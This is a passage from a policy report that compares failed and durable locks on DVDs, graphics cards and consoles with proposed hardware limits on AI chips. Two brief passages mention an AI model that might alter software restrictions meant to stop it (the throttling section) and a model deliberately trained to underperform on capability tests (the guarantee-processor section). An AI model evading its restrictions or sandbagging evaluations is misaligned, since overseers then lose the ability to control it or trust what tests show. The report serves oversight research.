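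Studios shortened the delays between cinema releases in different countries mainly for reasons other than owners unlocking their players. They wanted to open films abroad before pirated copies arrived, and internet publicity reached every country at once. *Windows of Opportunity*, a 2016 paper by Smith and Telang, explains that digital projection also removed the saving from reusing film prints abroad and greatly reduced the delays, although local holidays, dubbing and censorship could still hold a film back.

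Studios kept putting region codes on discs that had no cinema release to protect. Yu cites a 1960s James Bond film and films that went straight to video. Territorial contracts may explain this. Yu finds the idea convincing in theory but doubts that the contracts followed the regions closely. Europe and Japan shared region 2, although each was big enough for its own deals. It is also unknown how much the codes added to the value of these contracts.

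### Blu-ray and Ultra HD discs

Blu-ray, the DVD's high-definition successor, has three regions instead of the DVD's six geographical ones. Region A covers the Americas, Japan and much of East and Southeast Asia. Region B covers most of Europe, Africa, Australia and New Zealand, and region C includes China, Russia and South Asia. Many studios released Blu-ray discs without a region code. HD DVD, the rival format that lost to Blu-ray, never supported region codes.

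On computers, Blu-ray went back to the RPC-1 approach, in which only the playback software checks the region. Standalone Blu-ray players still enforce regions in their firmware.

Yu calls Blu-ray's move to three regions a "tacit admission" that the DVD system had not worked well in the market. But Blu-ray had stronger copy protection than DVD, and each disc could carry its own security software. The studios seem to have decided to keep fighting copying with technology but to mostly give up on territorial limits. Ultra HD Blu-ray, the later format for higher-resolution films, generally has no region limits.

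## What happened to later locks on devices that people owned?

The region lock may have failed mainly because it was weak. Drive makers had little reason to protect the firmware, and nobody outside the home could check it. Later manufacturers used signed firmware and hardware roots of trust, and some of them stood to lose a lot of money if owners got round the lock. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, an announcement of research grants, cites two such locks as models for AI hardware: Apple's block on iPhone apps from outside its App Store, and a limit that slowed cryptocurrency mining on some Nvidia graphics cards. Outsiders removed Nvidia's limit from most cards after little more than a year, but the iPhone's protections have become hard to break.

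### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because cryptocurrency miners were buying them too. Miners earn new coins by running huge numbers of calculations to verify transactions. Graphics cards were good at the calculations for Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrencies.

Nvidia responded with a limit on its new RTX 3060 card, which went on sale on 25 February 2021. Wuebbling (2021) explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver, the software a computer uses to operate the card, would look for signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed (the hash rate) by about half. Nvidia also launched separate processors, which could not display graphics, for professional miners.

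This limit is a closer precedent for AI chips than region codes are, because it slowed one kind of computation on a general-purpose processor without restricting others, and because Nvidia also makes the best-known AI chips.

Nvidia was confident that the limit would hold. Its head of communications, Bryan Del Rizzo, described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter*. The company also said that owners could not restore the full speed by going back to an older driver, XDA Developers reported in *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*. The system checked signatures on both the firmware and the driver, so owners could not simply write and install a version without the limit, as owners of DVD drives had done.

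### Nvidia's accidental release

Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia released a test driver for developers and other early users. It included code from internal development that turned off the limiter "in some configurations". Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies.

The cards accepted this driver because its signature was genuine, but a signature cannot show that the issuer meant to release the software. The driver also had no expiry date, so Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, expected that miners could use it indefinitely. Smith told a reader that every earlier driver for the card had contained the limit, so there was no unrestricted version to go back to before the mistake.

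The driver did less damage than it might have because it worked only on Windows, while industrial miners mostly used Linux, and because some of its other checks for mining still worked.

Nvidia then issued a driver with an updated limiter and required it for cards shipped from mid-May 2021, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. Newer cards would presumably have rejected the leaked driver. Nvidia also extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and had its partners label them "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. These models had first sold without a limit, and Wuebbling confirmed in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards already sold would keep their full speed. The DVD licensors had faced the same problem, since they could tighten the rules for new drives but not for those already in people's homes.

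### How outsiders removed the limit

The makers of mining software restored the lost speed in stages. One first got limited cards to about 70 percent of their full speed. In May 2022 another removed the limit completely on many models. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* describes a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti went from 85–88 million calculations per second to 117 million. Some owners of other cards saw no improvement.

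By 19 May, only two models still had any working limit, and they could mine at 90 percent of full speed (Harmer, 2022, *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*). As with DVD firmware, a few programmers did the difficult work and everyone else only had to install the result, though a few supposed unlocking programs contained malware.

Miners bypassed the limit with ordinary mining software, which suggests that they did not need to defeat the signature check on the card's firmware. A limit on one kind of work can fail even if the firmware is secure, because the device also has to detect that work reliably.

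In early 2022 a group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and threatened to publish it unless the company removed the limiter on its cards. Nvidia refused, and the group leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*. The group also threatened to publish its own bypass for the limiter but apparently never did.

Nvidia dropped the limit in October 2022. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that a new driver restored full speed, although the release notes did not mention the change. Ethereum had just changed how it verified transactions, which ended mining on graphics cards, so the limit no longer had a purpose.

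### Did the limit help gamers?

It is hard to tell whether the limit got more cards to gamers. NVIDIA reported in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* that nearly all desktop cards of that generation were shipping with the limit by early 2022, but that it had little idea how much mining affected demand. Harmer also found the limit's effect on prices hard to assess. TechPowerUp attributes the later fall in prices to the crash in cryptocurrency values and the change to Ethereum.

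Nvidia's separate mining processors brought in $550 million in the financial year that ended in January 2022, equal to about 4 percent of its gaming revenue. Their sales fell from $105 million to $24 million between the last two quarters of that year. If the limit was pushing miners towards these processors, it had stopped doing so on any large scale by then, although weaker demand for mining could also explain the fall.

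Nvidia's interests were mixed, because it earned money from every card a miner bought. In May 2022 it settled charges brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which found that mining had contributed significantly to the growth of Nvidia's gaming sales in its 2018 financial year and that the company had failed to disclose this (SEC, 2022). Still, Nvidia revised the limiter twice and refused to remove it under threat, so it seems to have wanted the limit to work.

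Nvidia's mining limit failed within weeks by the strictest standard, but many miners with limited cards lost a quarter or more of their Ethereum mining speed until May 2022. This may have been useful to Nvidia, since the limit only had to last as long as the mining boom.

Nvidia gave less protection to another restriction, which reserved fast, direct communication between GPUs for its data-centre products. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper critical of hardware export controls, explains that on consumer cards only the driver enforced this restriction. In 2024 a start-up published a modified driver that let RTX 4090 cards communicate directly. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that companies could use hardware-enabled mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service, and Nvidia had a clear commercial reason to keep the two product lines apart. But this lock failed because Nvidia had put it in software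 that others could replace.

### Early game consoles

Console makers have a stronger interest in their locks because they often sell the machine at a loss and make the money back on games. An owner who plays only copied games leaves them with that loss.

Early locks on games consoles still failed quickly. *Playstation 3 Hacking*, a 2010 blog post, lists how long each device lasted before someone got it to run unauthorised software. Nintendo's Wii lasted one month, Sony's PSP two months, Microsoft's first Xbox four months and the Xbox 360 a year. Most of these devices checked signatures on at least some of their software.

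Many owners fitted their game consoles with "modchips", small extra chips added to the circuit board. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) trace these modchips to mistakes in implementation and to the design of the security system. They disagree that no lock can survive an owner with a soldering iron.

The Xbox 360 had such a weakness in its DVD drive. Readers of the blog post pointed out that its list left out a 2006 attack in which people altered the drive's firmware so that the console would accept copied games. The main processor still ran only signed software, but it relied on the drive to check whether a disc was genuine. DVD drive firmware had also been the weak point of RPC-2, six years earlier.

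The PlayStation 3's locks went unbroken for about four years. The blog post attributes this largely to Sony letting owners install Linux, a free operating system, which left skilled hobbyists with little reason to attack the console. Sony left this option out of a new model in September 2009, and in April 2010 it removed the option from older consoles through an update that owners had to install to keep playing online. Two attacks succeeded before the end of that year. The group behind one of them gave the removal of Linux as its reason, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*.

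Several readers rejected this explanation and argued that most people who attacked consoles wanted to play copied games. The other attack of 2010 was a commercial product that let people play them, and one reader doubted that anyone could have developed it in the few months since the update. The timing therefore does not show whether the explanation is correct.

How long a lock lasts depends on both its strength and how hard people try to break it. The weak protection on Nintendo's GameCube lasted a year, apparently because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox.

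### The Xbox One

Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in 2013, assuming that its owner would attack it. Chen (2019), one of the engineers responsible, claimed in the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games.

Microsoft wanted bypassing the lock to cost an owner more than the price of ten games, or about $600, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which reports on another of Chen's talks. The company did not try to make the lock unbreakable. At that price, breaking it would save money only for people who meant to copy a lot of games.

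The console's security relied only on its main processor, whose parts were too small for an owner to modify at a reasonable cost. The engineers assumed that the owner could tamper with or replace everything else, including the disc drive, the hard drive and the memory. An altered disc drive, like those in the Xbox 360, should therefore not have been enough to get around the lock.

A dedicated security processor managed the checks at start-up. Each secret key was available only during the stage that needed it, so an attacker who took control later could not reach it. The console also refused older versions of its software, a defence called anti-rollback, so an owner could not reinstall a genuine version with a known flaw. Nvidia's leaked driver had caused a similar problem because it was genuine and its signature remained valid. The main system files were read-only and updates replaced them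 whole, so switching the console off and on returned it to a known state.

When Chen spoke in 2019, the design had kept piracy off the Xbox One for almost six years. 3mdeb mentions a group that took several consoles' chips apart and defeated their protections, but this evidently did not lead to anything ordinary owners could use. In March 2026, more than 12 years after the console's release, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed a successful physical attack on the code that starts the processor. TechSpot's *Hacker unveils exploit cracks unbreakable Xbox One silicon* calls it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences.

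Microsoft cannot repair the flaw with an update, because this start-up code is permanently fixed in the chip. The same limitation applies to any root of trust that is made unchangeable to stop owners from rewriting it.

Even so, the lock still has some use, because the attack works only on the 2013 model and requires several hardware changes to each console. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026) does not expect ordinary owners to attempt it. Microsoft had also replaced the Xbox One with a newer generation years earlier, so the attack could do the company little harm.

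### iPhones and online services

The lock on the first iPhone, released in 2007, lasted 11 days by the blog post's count, and the lock on the first iPad lasted one day in 2010. Both devices checked signatures on their start-up software and programs, so checking signatures does not guarantee a strong lock.

Apple's later devices have resisted attacks better. CNAS calls the Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, "highly reliable". The security researcher Rohlf (2024), who is much more sceptical about limits on AI chips, agrees that it has largely held up in recent years. Apple could learn from each attack, fix flaws through updates and improve the hardware in the next model.

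Customers also had good reasons to leave the locks in place, because they still wanted services from the manufacturer. iPhone owners want new apps and security updates, and many console owners want to play online. The Hacker News reports that Nintendo enforces its rules by banning a Switch from its online servers when it detects a modified console or a pirated game. Nintendo has to detect the change first, and the owner can still play offline, but altering a console makes it worth less.

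Cryptocurrency miners needed little from Nvidia after buying a card. The leaked driver already did everything they wanted, so they had no reason to install a newer one.

### What separated weak locks from strong ones

| Lock | Software checks | Did owners need the maker later? | Did the maker want the lock? | Time until broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD drive regions | No public requirement for signed firmware | No | Barely | Not recorded |
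| Nvidia's mining limit | Signed, but a leaked driver stayed valid | Very little | Yes, with mixed interests | About 14 months for a full bypass by outsiders |
| PlayStation 3 | Signed | For updates and online play | Yes | About 4 years |
| Xbox One | Signed, with older versions refused | For updates and online play | Yes | More than 12 years |
| First iPhone | Signed | For updates | Yes | 11 days |

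Signed software helped only when the checks covered every part that could affect the rule and the maker could withdraw a bad version. The Xbox 360's checks did not cover every such part, and Nvidia could not withdraw a bad version under its original limiter.

The effect of the maker's interest in the lock is harder to separate from the effect of the owner's continuing need for the maker, because Apple and the console companies had both advantages and makers of DVD drives had neither. The first iPhone shows that a motivated manufacturer can still build a weak lock, but motivation probably matters more over time, because someone has to keep paying to fix the lock and design better ones.

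The value of a bypass also matters, but only relative to the effort and money it takes. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 mining at full speed earned about $5 a day in profit, so removing the limit was worth roughly $2.50 a day or more per card. A miner with a thousand cards could gain thousands of dollars a day, which was a strong reason to look for a bypass. Playing a foreign DVD was worth far less, yet the region lock also failed, because each additional owner could copy someone else's bypass with almost no effort or money.

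Rohlf, like Burga, therefore wants the effort of an attack to rise with the number of devices. A design could achieve this by forcing the attacker to extract a different key from each chip. The Xbox One partly meets this goal, because other people can reuse the 2026 attack but must still modify each console by hand.

Rohlf also warns against relying on the iPhone's record, because someone trying to defeat an export control would invest far more than anyone has spent on unlocking phones. The same caution applies to the Xbox One, which Microsoft designed to defeat owners who wanted to save $600 on games. CNAS notes that commercial mechanisms are not usually built to resist well-resourced attackers with physical access to the hardware.

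## What usage limits have been proposed for AI chips?

Researchers have proposed several usage limits for AI chips, nearly all of which are still designs. The limits would have to hold against richer and more determined owners than console makers usually face. Location verification, which lets an outsider check roughly where a chip is, already works. It does not restrict the chip, but region locking depends on it, and other limits would be less useful without it.

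Ansari rates such mechanisms on a four-point scale. Currently deployable mechanisms have working systems or prototypes, and near-term ones need engineering but no basic research. Mechanisms that need R&D are plausible but have no working prototype. Nobody has a clear way to build the speculative ones. The last column of the table gives these ratings, which date from April 2026.

| Proposal | What the chip would do | Role | State | Readiness |
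|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification by signal timing | Answer challenges from servers in known places | Proves | Exists in Nvidia software | Near-term; needs R&D for strongly protected hardware |
| Region locking | Stop, or lose some functions, if nobody can confirm its location | Refuses | Outline of a design | Needs R&D; politically speculative |
| Offline licensing | Do a set amount of work for each licence | Refuses | Design | Near-term on existing security features; needs R&D to resist governments |
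| Embedded off-switches | Check licences in thousands of separate circuits | Refuses | Detailed design | Needs R&D |
| Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees | Send all its data through a second processor that checks rules | Reports and proves; can also refuse | Design | Needs R&D |
| Continuous slowing | Run more slowly by degrees | Refuses in part | Design tested in simulation | Not rated (published in July 2026) |

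### Measuring distance by signal time

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares ways of finding out where a chip is. GPS can locate a device to within about three metres, but its signals often don't reach inside data centres, and researchers have faked them for about $200. IAPS prefers measuring how long signals take to travel, which is less precise but harder to fake.

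A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. The signal travels both ways, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds) after sending it a message, the signal has covered at most 200,000 × 0.01 = 2,000 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore at most 1,000 kilometres from the server.

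A chip could be much closer than its reply time suggests, because anything that slows the reply makes the chip seem further away. The researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than a certain distance. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one could mean either that the chip has moved or that the network is busy.

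Indirect internet routes add to the uncertainty. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 kilometres through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although Moscow and New York are only about 7,500 kilometres apart. If the reply took the same route, timing could show only that the sender was within 11,050 kilometres, even without other delays.

The precision officials need depends on how far the chip is from the nearest border. Qingdao in China is about 600 kilometres from Seoul. A server next to a chip in Seoul would have to receive the chip's reply within 6 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in Qingdao. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad in Russia, so the limit for a chip in Gdansk would be 1 millisecond. These limits include the time it takes to sign the reply.

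The calculation can also use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second, which no special cable or radio link could exceed. But the chip in Seoul would then have only 4 milliseconds to reply, and more chips would fail the test even though they were where they were supposed to be. After some experiments with real network timings, IAPS thought that nearby chips might fail to prove their location in more than half of cases. Better calibration might reduce this rate, but IAPS thinks the problem still needs work.

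Each server narrows the chip's location to a circle, and using several servers narrows it further to the area where all the circles overlap. According to IAPS, timing methods are accurate to between about 10 and 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method and on where the servers are. This may be enough to show that a chip is outside a forbidden country, which is easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere.

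The server also has to identify which chip replied. It normally does this using the secret key stored in the chip, which someone with physical access might be able to extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel suggest identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead. Their proof of concept correctly re-identified up to 100 percent of GPUs, but only in small trials.

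Nvidia has developed software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays to Nvidia's servers, starting with its Blackwell chips, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. Nvidia designed it for data centre operators who want to track their own equipment, and installing it is optional. An export control system would also have to work when owners don't want to take part.

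### Signal timing or inspectors?

In a September 2026 CSET study, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed location methods for verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Repeatability matters because chips can be moved after an inspection. One smuggler set up 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre before sending them to China, and a single inspection before the move would have found every chip in place.

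The study considered inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software, and several electronic methods of locating chips. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The researchers compared inspections with signal timing in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up on suspicious results. This makes sense because a slow or missing reply can have an innocent explanation, and someone may have to visit the building to find out.

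CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". In 2024, IAPS had estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million (about the price of 40 H100 chips at $25,000 each) to set up and run for several years. The two estimates may not cover the same things, but CSET's wording suggests that a system covering American exports would cost more.

The study also stresses that location verification has significant shortcomings, which limit its value and have received too little attention. Signal timing works poorly near borders and on slow networks, and it cannot check chips in data centres with no outside connection. Companies may also fail to report problems, particularly when a chip has passed from a server manufacturer through a distributor and a reseller to a customer.

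CSET wants a single body to know where each chip should be and check that it is there, even if the chip's owner changes. This body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, the chip designers, or a trusted third party. An independent, BIS-certified operator would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Companies could initially choose their own verification method, and BIS could later decide whether to require a particular one.

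### Region locking

Region locking would limit a chip's use based on a check of its location. IAPS describes a version in which a chip would stop working completely if nobody could verify its location. In a milder version, the chip would lose some abilities, such as fast communication with other chips, until the owner showed the use was legitimate. IAPS compares region locking to printer cartridges that work only in printers from the same region.

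A region-locked chip is the closest proposal to a DVD region code, but it would depend on a measurement of its actual location. An RPC-2 drive could not detect where it was, so someone could set it to region 1, take it to France and continue to play American discs there. The owner of a region-locked chip could not choose its region, and moving the chip to a forbidden country should stop it from working.

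How well a region lock on a chip works depends on who measures the chip's location. IAPS warns that if the lock relied on GPS, the chip's owner could fake the signal without regulators knowing. The DVD lock had a similar weakness because it operated entirely inside the owner's home. If outside servers measured the location instead, they would record failed and missing checks.

Region locking would also make mistakes more serious. When a regulator only collects evidence, a failed location check on a chip that is where its owner says it is takes up some of an investigator's time, but with a region lock it could shut down the chip. Few companies would buy expensive processors that might stop working whenever a network changed its routes. The lock would need a much lower error rate than IAPS found in its experiments, or a long grace period for the owner to try again.

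The milder version would make chips less useful in large groups. Developers train leading models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a chip with slow connections is much less valuable to them. Ansari describes a related proposal that would limit communication outside an approved group of chips to less than one gigabyte per second, regardless of where the chips are located.

But developers are learning to train models with less communication. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are small by current standards. Ansari found no analysis of what speed limit would stop developers from training leading models without disrupting legitimate scientific computing, and considers such limits speculative.

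The main objection to region locking may be political. Ansari argues that many governments would not accept a system that let another country disable their chips. Several countries could share this power, but nobody has worked out in detail how. The Chip Security Act does not require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to the bill's text as quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

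### Offline licensing

A region-locked chip would need regular contact with a server that could time its replies. With offline licensing, the chip would need only occasional permission, which could reach it by any route. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the cycle:

1. The chip starts with a usage allowance of zero, so it cannot do useful work.
2. It generates a new random number, called a nonce, which the owner sends to the licensing authority.
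3. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that number.
4. The owner returns the licence to the chip, which checks the signature and confirms that the licence matches the number.
5. The chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance and subtracts from it with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

The chip generates a new random number after each licence, so an old licence no longer matches and the owner cannot reuse it. The allowance also returns to zero when the chip loses power, so the owner needs a new licence after every restart.

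In Petrie's design, a licence would last long enough, perhaps several days, for the owner to deal with a network failure. In an emergency, someone could carry the numbers and licences on a storage device. A data centre with no outside connection could therefore use this system, but not signal timing.

The chip stops by default because no one can reliably switch it off from a distance. Petrie points out that an "off" signal might never reach a chip in an unknown, shielded place without an internet connection. A smuggled chip would stop without a signal once its allowance ran out.

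RPC-2 drives also allowed a limited number of region changes, but a drive that had used them up still played discs from its last region. Its owner needed the manufacturer again only if that region was wrong. The owner of a licensed AI chip would have to go back to the authority every few days, a much stronger dependence than the one that helped Apple and the console makers.

A request for a licence does not show where the chip is, since the owner can relay the request from anywhere. The authority would still need location checks, inspections or other evidence to decide who should receive a licence. It could also attach conditions unrelated to location. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that licences could be used to enforce safety standards, and that rival countries might cooperate more readily if each were confident that the other was complying.

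Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a licence would slow to 1 percent of its normal performance rather than stop entirely. Intel already sells a similar product, Intel On Demand, which controls access to features of its processors. This suggests that licensing on a chip can be practical, but Intel's customers do not have the resources or motives of a government trying to train a forbidden AI model.

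This is why Ansari gives two ratings. Companies could soon build a licensing system on the security features that chips already have, but one that could resist a government with physical access needs more research. Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware version as the fastest way to introduce an off-switch. The later design moves the check out of the firmware because a sophisticated attacker might be able to defeat the firmware version at a single point.

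### Off-switches throughout the chip

Petrie proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" in each AI chip. Each block would go through the licensing cycle separately and control a simple but essential function, such as addition or sending data in the right direction. If a block had no valid licence, its function would stop and the chip's results would be wrong. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

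The blocks would take up little space. The circuit that checks a licence needs about 9,000 logic gates, the basic components of a digital circuit. At four transistors per gate, that makes about 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows up to 40,000 for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need at most 400 million transistors, equal to 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

Running the system would be a bigger task. Petrie estimates that an authority might issue about 36 trillion licences in five years. This matches a million chips with 10,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, or 20 billion licences a day. The authority's computers would have to sign more than 230,000 licences per second. Even with that many licences, the chance that a new random number would match an earlier one is about one in 10 trillion trillion.

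A thief who copied the authority's private keys could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy of the keys were lost, all the chips would permanently stop working. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to approve licences. These parties could be governments that had signed an agreement, so that none could unlock the chips alone. But several parties might take longer to agree, and the chips would stop if they took too long.

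Petrie mainly aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, even by a secret project with a budget of $1 billion, rather than to protect every chip. This fits the standard that few owners should be able to bypass a limit. Microsoft had a much easier target for the Xbox One, which was to resist attacks costing up to about $600 per console.

The design uses standard circuit components and would fit existing manufacturing methods, but it would apply only to new chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Chips without security blocks would remain in use during that time, as RPC-1 drives did after the switch to RPC-2.

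### A second processor that checks the rules

Embedded off-switches enforce one rule, that a chip may work only with a licence. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a system that could enforce many rules and change them after the chip is sold. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". All data and instructions would pass through this processor on their way in or out. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

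Since the guarantee processor would have access to everything that entered or left the chip, it could count the chip's calculations or identify the data a developer used. It could sign a statement about either without revealing the details. For example, a company could prove that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power, but keep the exact amount and the model secret. Guarantee processors on many devices could combine their records to cover a large training run.

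Besides reporting and proving, the guarantee processor could enforce rules, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model or a ban on operating outside an approved location. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set these rules. At one extreme, the owner alone could decide, perhaps to make a promise that customers or regulators could check. At the other, a rule could change only if enough governments agreed.

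This choice would determine whether the hardware served or restricted its owner. DVD buyers had no such choice, because the CSS licence had already set the rules. A government buying AI chips would probably ask who could change the rules later, and might reject a device that let a rival do so.

Some rules would also be much harder to enforce than others. Counting calculations is fairly simple, but a rule against training dangerous models requires a reliable test of what a model can do. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train a model to do badly on such tests, and that preventing this is a very difficult open problem. Nvidia's mining limit faced a simpler version of this problem, since the card had to detect mining before slowing it down.

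The guarantee processor might require a firmware update every three months and block the AI chip if the owner did not install it. This would have limited the damage from Nvidia's accidental driver release in 2021, because a faulty version would work for at most three months. Each update would in effect be a three-month licence, because whoever issued the updates could stop the chips by withholding the next one.

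Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that every country could check it for hidden functions. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. They hope that AI companies' desire to protect their models from theft and the United States' desire to enforce its export controls, both of which already exist, will help fund development. If they are right, chip makers would have a commercial reason to make the hardware secure, which DVD drive makers never had.

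Ansari raises two engineering concerns. All the chip's data would pass through the guarantee processor, and nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip. The processor would also be a single point of failure, whereas Petrie's security blocks are spread across the whole chip. But one processor in one enclosure is easier to protect physically than thousands of exposed blocks.

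### Slowing a chip by degrees

Shutting down a chip completely is a drastic response to a suspicion that may be wrong, and it can interrupt harmless work. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose controls that could slow a running chip a little or a lot. They are mainly concerned with an AI model that behaves dangerously even though its owner is honest. They argue that software restrictions may not stop such a model, because it might be able to change them.

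The four proposed controls restrict the chip's access to its own memory. An AI chip calculates so quickly that it often has to wait for data, so it slows down if the data arrives late or in smaller amounts. Three of the controls affect the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares. They reduce its size, delay its responses or limit how much data it can deliver at once. The fourth limits access to the smaller memories inside the chip's individual cores.

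Ma and colleagues tested the controls on a simulated A100, one of Nvidia's older data-centre chips, with calculations typical of language models. These models first process the user's text and then generate an answer piece by piece. When the simulated chip had only one-eighth of its usual cache, the first stage was up to 80 percent slower, but the second was hardly affected. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed the second stage by 80 percent and barely changed the first.

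With an 80 percent cut in performance, an hour's work takes five hours, though an owner with enough chips could compensate by using five times as many. The cut would still give people more time to investigate if a model began to behave dangerously, which is the situation Ma and colleagues have in mind. As a punishment for smuggling, it would be much weaker than RAND's proposed reduction to 1 percent of normal performance.

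The controls would be cheap to build because they adapt methods that chip designers already use. They need fewer than about 10,000 additional flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. After a change, performance settled within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, or at most 80 millionths of a second at a billion cycles per second. Lowering the chip's clock speed could cut performance even more, by up to 87 percent in one test, but Ma and colleagues did not develop that option further because it is less selective about which work it slows.

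They also leave open how the system would detect a threat. The chip itself could monitor the model's behaviour, but this would require a better understanding of how AI models work. Alternatively, a trusted authority could send a signed order to slow the chip. This might work in a cooperative company's data centre, but a smuggler could evade it by keeping the chip offline. To limit a hostile owner, the chip would have to run slowly unless it received permission to run at full speed, as with offline licensing.

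Ma and colleagues assume that an attacker may have physical access to the chip, but that nobody can alter the hardware inside it.

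## Could an owner rewrite an AI chip's firmware as drive owners did?

Many of these proposals depend on firmware that the chip's owner cannot replace. Unlike a DVD drive, a current Nvidia data-centre GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the protections on Nvidia's two recent chip families, which include the H100 and the B200.

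### Signed firmware and older versions

Each of these GPUs has a root of trust on the chip and a key that Nvidia fuses into it. When the GPU starts, it checks the firmware's signature and runs only firmware that Nvidia signed. Hardware then prevents anyone from changing the loaded firmware until the chip restarts and repeats the check. If an owner alters the stored copy, it won't run without a new signature, and only Nvidia has the key to make one.

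A signature check alone would still accept an old firmware version with a known flaw. Devices commonly prevent this by storing a version number that can only go up. If version 7 fixes a flaw in version 6, installing it raises the stored number to 7, and the device then refuses version 6 even though its signature is genuine. O'Gara and colleagues include such one-way counters among the components of hardware-enabled mechanisms.

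Nertney and Mandakolathur list attacks that use older software among the threats Nvidia addresses, but they do not explain how the chip recognises an old version. This kind of protection also begins only when the owner installs the update. An owner who wants nothing more from the manufacturer has little reason to install it, so some designers would make firmware expire.

### Attestation and confidential computing

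On these GPUs, attestation is part of confidential computing, a mode that keeps a customer's data and programs secret while the chip works on them. A hospital, for example, might use it to keep a cloud company's staff from seeing patient records on a rented GPU. The GPU encrypts everything that enters or leaves it. Before the hospital's program starts, the GPU supplies evidence of its identity, firmware version and settings, and the program runs only if this evidence passes a check. Nvidia also closes off connections that engineers normally use for debugging.

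According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the system separates the privileges of the model owner, the data owner and the supplier of the computers. Nvidia has therefore already designed for an untrustworthy hardware owner, but it did so to protect a customer's secrets, whereas a usage limit would have to enforce a rule on that owner. A company that trains models on its own chips has no outside customer to insist on the attestation, so a regulator would have to.

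Confidential computing also works only if the operator switches it on and the server has a suitable Intel or AMD processor. It can protect work spread across as many as eight GPUs, according to Nvidia's paper of August 2025, although Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it did not yet support work on several GPUs. Traffic between the GPUs in a group is encrypted on Blackwell chips but not on Hopper chips. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the protection extends to a whole rack of the newer Rubin chips, which is still tiny compared with a training cluster of 100,000 chips.

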